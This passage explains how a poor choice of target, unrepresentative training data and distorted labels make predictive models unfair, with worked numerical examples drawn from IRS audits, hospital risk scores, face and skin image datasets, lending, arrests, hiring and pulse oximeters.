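The rules that use true amounts make no prediction errors, so the difference between them comes entirely from the target. With perfect knowledge, the IRS would audit black claimants at nearly twice the rate of others if it targeted overclaimed credits, but at less than half the rate of others if it targeted all unpaid tax.

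The gap reverses because the two objectives find different mistakes. Most overclaimed credits involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and this error occurs on about 27 per cent of black claimants' returns and 16 per cent of others'. This is probably partly because black Americans are less likely to be married, and someone who lives with a partner generally can't claim the partner's child. The amount overclaimed also can't exceed the credit itself, which for the EITC was at most $6,143 in 2014, while hidden business income has no such limit. The claimants who hide the most income are disproportionately not black, and some of them earn far too much to qualify for the credit.

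Audits chosen under the credit objective also find less money, which would matter even to a tax office unconcerned with race. They are cheaper, since checking a return with little business income costs the IRS about $23, compared with $370 for a return with a lot of it. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax found by abandoning the credit objective would still far exceed the extra cost, though the IRS might have to audit fewer people at first.

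The actual system's divergence, d(x), depends on what the IRS wanted. For black claimants, it is 3.00 − 0.74 = 2.26 percentage points if the IRS wanted to find unpaid tax, and 3.00 − 2.31 = 0.69 points if it wanted to find overclaimed credits. In the second case, the choice of target explains none of the 0.69 points. The researchers suspect uneven prediction errors, partly because the birth records of children on black taxpayers' returns more often lack information about the father.

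The Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024) says in an advisory letter that outside pressure to crack down on overpayments influenced how IRS staff set the algorithms. Congress did not require the IRS to put credits first. IRS managers have since said their goal is to select taxpayers solely on their risk of noncompliance, and credits alone are too narrow a target for that goal.

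### What the IRS did afterwards

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings. By September, the IRS (2023) had broadly confirmed them through its own research. It promised far fewer postal audits focused on credits, and it had already changed how its risk scores use information about where children live.

*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS, found that the IRS cut new EITC audits from 183,607 to 86,521 in a year in the division that handles most of these cases. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned two pilots. One, which began in August 2024, uses machine learning to look for doubtful business expenses, and so tests whether a broader target would narrow the disparity. Neither pilot had produced results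 when TIGTA reported, and the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity.

Cutting the number of audits is different from changing the target. If the IRS halved the audit rate for every kind of EITC claimant, the rate would fall from 3.00 to 1.50 per cent for black claimants and from 1.04 to 0.52 per cent for others. The gap would shrink from 1.96 to 0.98 percentage points, but black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

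The IRS also judged its selection software by a doubtful measure. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) explains that the main measure was the "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no extra revenue. A low rate is supposed to show that the IRS is selecting people who broke the rules. But when someone doesn't answer the IRS's letters, the agency disallows the claim and counts the audit as a success. The IRS's own research found that black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Since the agency plans new audits partly from past results, it may come to select more people who don't reply. GAO recommended also calculating the rate without these cases, and in January 2025 the IRS said it planned to do so.

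### If every target is a proxy

Calling one target wrong may seem arbitrary if no target exactly matches what the operator wants. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are. Figures for total unpaid tax are incomplete because even a line-by-line audit misses some income. Chatbot developers who train on user ratings also use a proxy for good answers.

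The premise is true, but proxies can still be better or worse, and one can learn something about their errors without ever observing Q. Take two targets on the same scale and subtract one from the other:

T₁(x) − T₂(x) = (Q(x) + e₁(x)) − (Q(x) + e₂(x)) = e₁(x) − e₂(x)

The unknown quantity cancels out, so if the difference between the two targets is larger for one group than for another, at least one target has an error that varies between the groups.

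The subtraction doesn't show which target is at fault. That takes evidence whose errors have a different cause. In the hospital study, blood tests and blood pressure readings agreed with the diagnoses and not with the bills, so cost looks like the worse target. But two targets can share an error. If people who avoid doctors have both low bills and few diagnoses, the subtraction cancels part of the error along with Q. The 26.7 per cent in the hospital table is therefore a better estimate than 14.1 per cent of the share of places that should go to black patients, but it may still be too low.

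### Comparing candidates

Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment works as a general procedure. A developer lists the plausible targets, trains one model on each using the same cases and features, and compares whom the models select and how well each model does on the other targets. In the hospital data, changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions lowered the share of costs captured by 4.4 percentage points and raised the share of conditions captured by 4.3 points. The models looked similar by these measures, but the share of black patients among those selected differed by 12.6 points. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily have thought that the choice of target hardly mattered.

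The comparison may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied a method called AEquity to the same three targets and reports that 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, were enough to identify the least biased one.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a different kind of check. It assumes that the ideal target is unobservable and tests a finished model against several acceptable proxies and an "impermissible" one, which the model should not predict. The impermissible proxy could be a sensitive attribute such as race, or just the wrong outcome. For the IRS, it could naturally be whether a taxpayer fails to reply. A model that predicted failure to reply better than it predicted unpaid tax would be suspect, even if it had a good no-change rate.

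Sometimes an operator has to keep a flawed target because nothing better is on record. The operator can still limit the damage by choosing which features the model uses. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this choice for the same care-management programmes. Suppose the model uses each patient's distance from a clinic. Among people with four conditions, it predicts $12,000 for those who live close, like Ana, and $7,000 for those who live far away, like Ben. Without the distance, it predicts $9,500 for both if equal numbers live close and far away. Carla's prediction is then at most $9,000, so Ana and Ben get the two places. Removing the distance makes the model less accurate at predicting bills but improves its ranking of patients by need.

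*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) takes a related approach. It describes each case to the model through interpretable criteria, like those in a marking rubric, so the model has less opportunity to learn unjustified preferences from its labels. Such methods depend on the remaining features not revealing the same information. A list of past specialist visits, for instance, would reveal much of what the distance did.

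### When no target is good enough

Sometimes no available target is adequate. The hospital wanted to help the patients who would benefit most from the programme, but no patient's record shows what would have happened both with and without it. Better records of illness would not settle who those patients are, because the sickest may not benefit most. Some may be too ill for extra appointments to help.

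An operator can sometimes collect the missing information. The IRS's random audits are expensive and intrusive, but without them nobody could have compared the two objectives. A hospital with more eligible patients than places could fill some places by lottery and see which kinds of patient did better than similar patients who missed out. It still wouldn't know how much any one person benefited, but it could train a model on the average benefit for each kind of patient.

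If this is impossible, or if the candidate targets select very different people and no outside evidence favours one target, a model has nothing suitable to learn. The operator can leave the ranking to people, who face the same uncertainty but can ask a patient why she hasn't seen a doctor. Or it can use the software for a task that fits its target. The care-management model predicted medical bills well for both black and white patients, so a finance department could have used it to plan next year's budget.

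## Incomplete and unrepresentative training data

Even if a hospital has found a good target for its model, it can train the model only on the patients in its records. If the patients it later treats differ from those, the model has to extrapolate and may go wrong in the same way every time.

Data can be incomplete in three ways. First, a developer can sample the wrong population. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a model built on people in Boston and used in Indianapolis. Second, a developer can sample the right population but get few cases of a rare kind. If 5 per cent of adults aged 18 to 40 are pregnant, a representative sample of 1,000 contains about 50 pregnant people. Third, an organisation can have every case on file but not every outcome. A bank knows the income of the loan applicants it turned down, but not whether they would have repaid.

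### Rare groups and the average

Suppose a model gets 4 per cent of cases wrong in a group that makes up 95 per cent of the population, and 24 per cent wrong in the group that makes up the rest. Its overall error rate is

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 3.8% + 1.2% = 5%

If the model did as well for the small group as for the large one, the total error rate would be 4 per cent. An error rate six times as high in the small group raises the total by one percentage point, to 5 per cent, and a developer who sees only the total has no reason to look further. The developer also has little incentive to fix the problem, because halving the small group's error rate would lower the total by 0.6 points, and so would lowering the large group's rate from 4 to about 3.4 per cent.

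Reporting errors by group exposes the failure only if the test includes enough cases from the small group. A test of 200 cases includes about ten. Even if the true error rate for the group is 24 per cent, there is roughly a one in four chance that the model gets at most one of those ten wrong and appears to work well for the group.

Models tend to make more errors on rare groups because what they learn about them depends heavily on which examples happen to be in the training data. If a hospital's records include four pregnant patients with a certain symptom and by chance none of them was ill, a model trained on those records may learn that the symptom is harmless in pregnancy. A model trained on four different patients at another hospital might learn the opposite. These errors are random across hospitals and would average out, but each hospital uses one model, which repeats the same mistake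 for every such patient, so the divergence is systematic for those patients.

### Photographs from the wrong places

Some of the best-known evidence on unrepresentative samples comes from *No Classification without Representation* (2017), in which Shankar, Halpern and colleagues traced the origins of the photographs in ImageNet. They could locate only some of the 14 million images in its 2011 release. Of those, about 45 per cent were from the United States and 1 per cent from China, the shares that Suresh and Guttag quote, and 2.1 per cent were from India. In Open Images, a newer collection, the American share was about 32 per cent, but the Indian and Chinese shares were no higher.

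The researchers then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures on the web from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to mistake Indian bridegrooms for chain mail, a kind of armour. In every case the researchers checked, the face influenced the answer more than the clothes or any other part of the picture. The test may have been too easy, because the participants used web search, which itself relies partly on image classifiers, so they may never have come across the pictures that classifiers handle worst.

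Some of the gaps were in the list of categories. The helpers struggled to find local examples of "infielder", a position in baseball, and adding more photographs from India would not change that. Shankar and colleagues attribute much of the problem to people adopting these collections, because they were free, for purposes other than the ones researchers had built them for.

The same kind of gap can arise where nobody is treated unfairly. According to *Bugs in the Data* (2022), 62 per cent of ImageNet's pictures of a "jay" show the blue jay, an American species. The jay found in European gardens is mostly pinkish brown, so a model trained on these pictures may well fail to recognise it.

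### Tests with the same gap

Developers usually test a model on cases set aside from the same collection as its training data, so a group that is rare in training is also rare in the test. The shared benchmarks they use to compare models can have gaps too.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that dark-skinned women made up 7.4 per cent of the face benchmark Adience and 4.4 per cent of IJB-A, which the US government had developed to be geographically diverse. They then built their own benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Dark-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of it. In April and May 2017 they used it to test three commercial products that label a face as male or female.

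| Error rate | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The mix of faces in a test can make the same product look much better or worse. Suppose Microsoft's error rate for each group stays as it is in the table, but the groups have the shares they had in IJB-A. The overall error rate becomes

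0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% = 2.2%

This is about a third of the 6.3 per cent on the new benchmark, and a customer could easily conclude from it that the product works for everyone.

Poor photographs don't fully explain the gap. Image quality varied between parliaments, but the South African portraits were consistent and included many people of both skin types. On these, Microsoft's product made no errors except on dark-skinned women, 23.8 per cent of whom it misclassified. Too few dark-skinned women in the training data is a likely cause, but Buolamwini and Gebru could not trace the errors to that data because the companies had not said what it was.

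### Skin images in 2026

Medical imaging datasets still have large gaps. In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) combined 29 public collections into one of more than 1.1 million skin images. The two darkest of the six skin types that dermatologists use accounted for 5.8 per cent of the images, against 43.8 per cent in the researchers' worldwide baseline. Children accounted for 3.0 per cent, against 31.2 per cent in the baseline. The 5.8 per cent figure is approximate because few of the images came with a skin type, so the researchers used a model to estimate it.

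Growth alone has not closed these gaps. The collections gained over a million images between 2017 and 2025, but in most years the new images differed from the existing ones little more than a random sample of those existing images would have. Gröger and colleagues also found that several supposedly separate collections were nearly identical. A developer who trains on one and tests on another may think the test is independent when it repeats much of the training data.

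*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) found that diseases missing from the training data may matter more than a shortage of pictures of dark skin. A model trained on images of skin cancer and similar growths had a balanced accuracy (the success rate averaged over categories so that common ones don't dominate) of 0.62 on familiar conditions. It scored 0.21 on a collection dominated by other conditions, such as eczema and infections, where guessing among the seven categories would score about 0.14. On a third collection, with similar diseases across skin tones, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 0.10 to 0.18 for the four models tested, and the worst group was not always the darkest.

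The skin-tone result is weak evidence because each group had only 55 to 77 test images and the tasks were not equally hard. All the new test images also came from the United States. Still, a clinic that mostly treats eczema and infections would probably gain little from more pictures of moles, whatever the skin tone.

### Outcomes missing for people who were refused

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of these borrowers default. Its records show a default rate of 10 per cent. If 30 per cent of the 400 rejected applicants would also have defaulted, that adds another 120 defaults, and the rate for all applicants is 180 ÷ 1,000 = 18 per cent. The records are accurate, and the 10 per cent rate is misleading only if the lender applies it to all applicants.

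In the selective labels problem, past decisions determine which cases get a label. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to find out whether he would fail to return.

Lenders rarely learn how much riskier their applicants as a whole are than the ones they approve. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, could measure the difference because it had approved 1,967 applications at random. In the Monedo data used in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), 66 per cent of these borrowers fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39 per cent of those approved in the usual way.

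Testing a model on approved loans makes it look better than it is, because an earlier model has already rejected most of the riskiest applicants. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, about 1.4 per cent of the people a model approved defaulted in such a test. When the model had to choose among all applicants, about 21 per cent of those it approved defaulted.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

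One remedy is to reweight the approved loans so that they resemble the full set of applicants. Suppose the lender's records show who has a steady job:

| | Applicants | Approved | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 500 | 450 | 27 | 6% |
| Irregular work | 500 | 150 | 33 | 22% |

Each approved borrower with irregular work now counts as 500 ÷ 150 = 3.3 applicants, and each one with a steady job counts as 1.1. The estimated default rate for all applicants is ½ × 6% + ½ × 22% = 14%, which is closer to the true rate of 18% but still too low.

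The method assumes that people with the same recorded features default equally often whether or not the lender approved them. On that assumption, 80 of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, but the real number is 120. The estimate could be this far off if loan officers rejected people who seemed evasive about their debts and never recorded that.

Reweighting also requires the lender to have approved some applicants of every kind. If it had refused everyone with irregular work, there would be no approved applicants from that group to count 3.3 times. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the decision-makers knew nothing beyond the recorded features. More recent methods still depend on these conditions. *Identification and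 Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by assuming both.

A lender unwilling to assume either can calculate bounds on the default rate. At best, none of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, and at worst all of them would have, so the true rate must lie between 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6 per cent and 460 ÷ 1,000 = 46 per cent, a range too wide to be much use.

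*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) narrows the range by limiting how much rejected applicants can differ from approved ones with the same features. If rejected applicants are at least as likely to default as those approved applicants, and at most twice as likely, then between 80 and 160 of them would have defaulted. The overall default rate is then between 14 and 22 per cent, which includes the true rate of 18. With a limit of 1.25 times, the range is 14 to 16 per cent, which excludes the true rate. The lender's own records can't show which limit is right, but the limit is stated, so anyone who disagrees with it can recalculate the range with a different one.

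Rambachan and colleagues applied this method to 372,346 loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded about a third of them. Among funded loans, the squared error of a credit score was 24 per cent larger for applicants with below-median incomes. They calculated that this difference could disappear among all applicants only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. Someone who knows the bank's customers can judge whether that is plausible.

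Other data can narrow the range further:

- *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) checks whether rejected mortgage applicants fell behind on their other loans in the next two years. This works if a missed credit card payment reveals as much about rejected applicants as about approved ones.
- *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one decision-maker may approve a person whom another would refuse. If a lender assigns applications to its officers at random and one of them approves 90 per cent, only 10 per cent of her outcomes are missing. The worst-case bounds from her cases are then 10 points wide instead of 40.

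The lender can also pay to learn the missing outcomes, as Monedo did. Suppose it gains 100 on a good loan, loses 900 on a bad one, and approves 40 of the 400 rejected applicants at random. About 12 will default, so the experiment costs the lender roughly 12 × 900 − 28 × 100 = 8,000 and leaves those 12 people with a default on their record. Allowing for chance, the lender can then estimate that 16 to 44 per cent of the rejected applicants would default, and 12 to 24 per cent of all applicants. These estimates require no assumption about what its loan officers knew.

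Better estimates don't necessarily produce much better models. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that no earlier study of reweighting had found a significant improvement. On Monedo's data, a model that ignored rejected applicants would have approved a group with 23.9 per cent bad risks. Reweighting lowered this to 23.5 per cent, and Kozodoi and colleagues' method lowered it to 22.1 per cent. They found it more worthwhile to correct the test, so that the lender knew what losses to expect.

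### When to collect more

More data helps when the existing records are sound and the new ones contain cases that were missing, but not when the new cases pass through the same filter. With ten times as many applications, the lender would have 6,000 approved loans and 600 defaults. The default rate among approved loans would still be 10 per cent, and the worst-case bounds would still be 6 and 46 per cent.

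For rare groups, how data is collected matters more than how much is collected. A hospital that wants records of 1,000 pregnant patients would need a random sample of about 20,000 adults under 40. A maternity clinic could supply the 1,000 records directly, but women who attend it may differ from those who don't, which would create a new gap.

A few examples are sometimes enough to adapt a model to unfamiliar cases. Kunwor and colleagues gave each of their models ten labelled images per category from the collection of unfamiliar conditions. DermLIP, which had already learned from a broad range of skin images, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.41, while the cancer model stayed at 0.19. Before paying for more data, a developer can also plot accuracy against the amount of data used so far.

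Making data more representative can also put the privacy of the people who supply it at risk. To find out whether a group is missing, someone has to record or guess who belongs to it, which may mean asking about race, pregnancy or illness. Members of a rare group are also easier to identify from their records. Gröger and colleagues attribute the shortage of children's images partly to strict rules on consent and privacy, and partly to archives' focus on skin cancer, which is rare in children. Rules that protect children's privacy can therefore make diagnostic tools less reliable for them.

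Buolamwini and Gebru avoided much of this problem by using politicians' portraits, which governments had already published under permissive licences. This limited their sample to posed adults, and they suspected that error rates would be higher on everyday photographs. They also pointed out that groups missing from benchmarks can still be frequent targets of the technology. At the time, American police could search the faces of at least 117 million people, and were more likely to run such searches on African Americans. Better training data might spare some African Americans a false match, but collecting it would put even more of their faces on file.

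## Wrong labels and distorted measurements

Suppose that 10 per cent of residents in each of two districts, Northside and Southside, commit an offence in a given year. The police patrol Northside heavily and detect 60 per cent of its offenders, but they detect only 30 per cent of Southside's. Their records cover every resident of both districts, so no group is missing or rare. Yet the recorded rates are 6 per cent in Northside and 3 per cent in Southside, which makes Northside look twice as dangerous.

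More records of the same kind only make the false ratio of two more certain:

| Residents in each district | Recorded offenders | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 and 3 | 0.5 to 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 60 and 30 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 6,000 and 3,000 | 1.9 to 2.1 |

The true ratio is 1. With 100 residents per district, the estimate is at least vague enough to include it.

If the police never record an innocent person as an offender, then

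recorded rate = true rate × detection rate

Differences in detection between groups distort the comparison, but a low detection rate that is the same everywhere does not. If 10 per cent of people offended in both districts and the police detected 30 per cent of them, both would show a rate of 3 per cent. The records don't show whether detection differs, because a recorded rate of 6 per cent could result from 10 per cent offending with 60 per cent detection or from 6 per cent offending with perfect detection.

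### Past decisions as labels

A label that records someone's decision shows what that person thought of the case. Suppose three of a company's ten recruiters take 20 points off every woman's score. A woman who applies then has a 30 per cent chance of losing 20 points. A model trained on all ten recruiters' scores to minimise squared error learns their average, so it takes 6 points off every woman.

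The best-known case is Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which the company began building in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) draws on accounts from five people familiar with the project. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

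Dastin explains that the models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. This explanation is incomplete because he doesn't report what label the models learned from. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied and Amazon hired 10 per cent of each. A model that predicts who gets hired would, chance aside, not learn to penalise "women's". It would learn a penalty if Amazon had hired only 5 per cent of equally qualified women. But a model that scores how closely a résumé resembles those of past hires could learn the penalty even from equal hiring rates, because 90 of the 100 hires were men. Someone has to correct the labels if unequal decisions caused the problem, but if resemblance caused it, the developers could compare the people Amazon hired with those it rejected.

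The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and Dastin's sources called its results almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### Arrests as a record of crime

An arrest list, even an accurate one, is a poor measure of crime, just as medical bills are a poor measure of medical need. American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release, and developers train the scoring tools on rearrests because nobody has a record of every new offence. Even the dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool used in Florida, was largely about how well it predicted rearrest.

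According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), many tools still count any new arrest, including drug arrests, which may bias their estimates. Drug arrests depend heavily on where police look, and patrols can produce the arrest data later used to justify them. One possible solution is to count only arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white. Within a state, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault.

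Much of this difference arose because police forces that dealt with a larger share of black offenders made arrests less often. Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Police may put less effort into solving less serious violence against black victims, or black communities may be less willing to cooperate with police after a history of over-policing. Either way, a tool trained on these arrests could understate the risk of black offenders relative to white ones, while one trained on drug arrests could overstate it.

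The researchers also found no single correction for race. When they used regression to allow for other details of the crimes, both the size and the direction of the racial difference depended on which crimes they included. Arrest rates varied widely by place and type of offence, so a tool could severely underestimate the risk of reoffending for some groups, such as sex offenders.

### Comments and dialect

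Companies that moderate online comments often train their software on examples that annotators have marked as abusive or harmless. Suppose someone writes "you jammy sod" to a friend who has won a raffle. In Britain this is an affectionate way of calling someone lucky, but an annotator from elsewhere may recognise only the insult.

Developers commonly ask several annotators and take the majority's answer. If each of three annotators independently misreads an ordinary comment 20 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in

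3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of cases. But if none of them knows the dialect and each misreads the phrase 70 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in 78.4 per cent of cases. Voting helps when each annotator is usually right and makes matters worse when each is usually wrong. High agreement is no safeguard either, since annotators who all misunderstand a phrase in the same way agree perfectly.

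Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose 30 out of 100 people find a joke about a religion offensive, and most of the 30 belong to that religion. The majority label is "harmless", but the 30 weren't wrong about being offended. The operator has to decide whose reactions matter. If it keeps all the votes and records who cast them, it can make that decision openly and change it later. Once a developer has reduced the votes to one label, a model trained on that label can't learn that anyone objected.

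### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

An instrument can make the same kind of error without any human judgement. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and calculates from the light absorbed how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* showed in experiments on pigs that skin pigment makes the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen. The device therefore responds too weakly when oxygen falls.

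*Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, reports that 17 of 18 studies of past hospital records found inaccuracies in pulse oximeter readings related to ethnicity. Ethnicity is only a rough guide to skin colour, so Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin with a spectrophotometer for *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested five fingertip devices that England's National Health Service had supplied to Covid patients at home. The 903 participants were in intensive care, where staff could compare each reading with a sample of arterial blood.

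At the same true oxygen level, the devices read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. This difference matters because patients were advised in the scheme's guidance to seek medical help at a reading of 94 per cent or below. When the true level was 92 per cent or lower, the devices read above this cut-off in 7.6 to 62.2 per cent of measurements on dark skin and 1.2 to 26.9 per cent on light skin, depending on the model.

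A small shift can have this effect because so many readings lie near the cut-off. Suppose a patient's true level is 92 per cent and readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the average reading is 92 on light skin and 93 on dark skin, about 16 per cent of readings on light skin and 31 per cent on dark skin exceed 94. The average squared error, which is d(x)² plus the variance, rises only from 4 to 5. The usual accuracy measure for oximeters is the square root of this average, and Martin and colleagues found that it barely reflected the differences by skin tone.

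The devices did better on dark skin in two respects. False alarms were less common, and at high oxygen levels, where all five devices read too low, the upward shift brought readings closer to the truth. Poor circulation in critically ill patients may have made the gap larger than it would be at home.

The international standard for oximeters requires tests on only ten people and doesn't mention skin tone. In January 2025 the American regulator, the FDA, proposed that manufacturers test devices across the range of skin colours. Its draft recommends at least 150 participants, but Martin and colleagues object that it would still accept a 1.5-point difference across a range of skin tones similar to the one they studied. The draft also leaves out the many oximeters that companies sell to the public as "wellness" products.

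The FDA had warned about skin pigmentation in 2021, according to its *Pulse Oximeters*, but it has been slow to settle its advice. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the topic among those "under construction" rather than on either of its two priority lists. Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* reports that in October 2026 the agency made finalising the guidance a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

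A sensor's errors can end up in the labels used to train a model. Sleep clinics often use oximeters to count how many times an hour a patient's breathing falters. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that scoring by oxygen level identified roughly 20 per cent fewer airflow-defined events in black participants than in white ones. If a white patient's score is 16 events an hour, a black patient with the same breathing might get about 13, below the usual cut-off of 15 for moderate sleep apnoea. A model trained on these diagnoses would learn to classify such a patient's illness as mild, even if it never received an oximeter reading.

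### Accurate records of an unjust world

Now suppose Northside has worse schools and fewer jobs, and its true offence rate is 12 per cent against Southside's 8 per cent. With the same detection rates as before, the records show 7.2 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 3. This breaks down as

3 = 2 × 1.5

where the 2 comes from unequal detection and the 1.5 from a real difference in offending. Perfect records would remove the 2 and leave the 1.5.

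People can agree on all these numbers and still disagree about what a court's software should do with the 1.5. One judge may want the most accurate estimate of whether a defendant will offend again. Another may think it wrong to hold someone in jail partly because the state neglected the place where he grew up. More data on offending won't settle this, because the judges disagree about the intended output.

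A lender can face the same question. If employers unfairly pay women less and some women miss more payments as a result, the repayment records accurately reflect the effects of unfair pay. The lender can base its decisions on those records, or accept some extra losses to avoid passing those effects on. An engineer can estimate the cost of each policy, but someone with the authority to set the lender's aims has to choose between them.

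A lender who mistakes a real difference for a recording error may "correct" the default rates and give women loans they can't afford, when lower interest rates would have helped them more. If unequal detection is instead mistaken for a real difference in crime, people will keep being jailed for living where the police patrol. The two problems are hard to separate in practice, because a threefold difference in the records could come from a twofold real difference and 1.5 times the detection, or from no real difference and three times the detection.

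### Why removing a feature often fails

A common response to unfair bias is to remove the sensitive feature, such as sex or race, from the data. Amazon's engineers tried something similar when they made their programs neutral to the terms they had found. But the system also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés, and nobody could be sure that other words would not also act as substitutes for sex.

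Substitutes can be hard to recognise. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether intensive care patients were black or white from four vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. The two groups were equal in size and similar in age, diagnosis and severity of illness. Given one patient from each group, the best model could tell which was which about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

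The oximeter was an important source of this information. The same kind of model scored 72 per cent using heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings. When the researchers replaced the oximeter readings with oxygen levels from arterial blood, the score fell to 60 per cent. A hospital that deletes race from its records but keeps the oximeter readings therefore keeps some of the information about race, along with the measurement error.

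Removing a sensitive feature can create an error. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out that men and women with similar criminal histories may reoffend at different rates. Suppose a group with similar histories has equal numbers of men and women, and 40 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women reoffend. A tool that ignores sex would estimate everyone's risk at 30 per cent, which is 10 points too low for the men and 10 points too high for the women. Including sex would fix this, where the law allows it.

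Sometimes removal does help, as it did with distance from a clinic in the care-management example. Suppose two people each have three arrests from the past year, one in Northside and one in Southside. At the detection rates above, those arrests suggest 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 offences in Northside and 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 in Southside. If both people's offending falls halfway back towards an average of two, then next year looks like this:

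| | Offences | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Northside | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Southside | 6.0 | 1.8 |

If a model uses the district and predicts arrests correctly, it ranks the Northside resident as the greater risk, although he will commit fewer offences. Without the district, it gives both people the same score, which is still wrong but does not reverse their order.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* turns this into a rule. A developer should drop a feature if, among people who are alike in the other features, it is positively related to the recorded label but negatively related to the true outcome, or the other way round. When the prediction is linear in that feature, dropping it is guaranteed to reduce the squared error in predicting the true outcome. Data can show how the feature relates to the label, but developers usually have to assume how it relates to the true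 outcome. The paper applies the idea to 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one US county, using simulated data on their later offending because no record of it existed. If errors in the labels are just random noise, extra features generally still help.

### Correcting the records

Relabelling works when the original evidence still exists. A company can show disputed comments to people who speak the dialect, or have new raters score old résumés with the names removed. It must assume that the new raters know more than the old ones or at least don't share their error. Raters who also think "executed" sounds more competent will reproduce part of the bias. Relabelling can't account for crimes that police never detected, because police have no records of them.

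In such cases an independent measurement may help, such as arterial blood samples for oximeters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites research in Seattle that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that concentrated policing led to higher arrest rates for black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another study compared speeding tickets with speeds estimated from mobile phone movements, and found that ticketing differed between neighbourhoods even after allowing for how much people sped.

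The second measurement can contain errors, as long as they don't differ between the groups in a way that distorts the comparison. Suppose researchers survey residents about their own offending. If everyone answers honestly, the survey finds 10 per cent in both of the original districts. If half of Southside's offenders deny offending, the survey finds 5 per cent there and 10 per cent in the other district, which is another false ratio of two. The people measured must also resemble those the system will serve, so results from intensive care may not hold exactly for patients at home.

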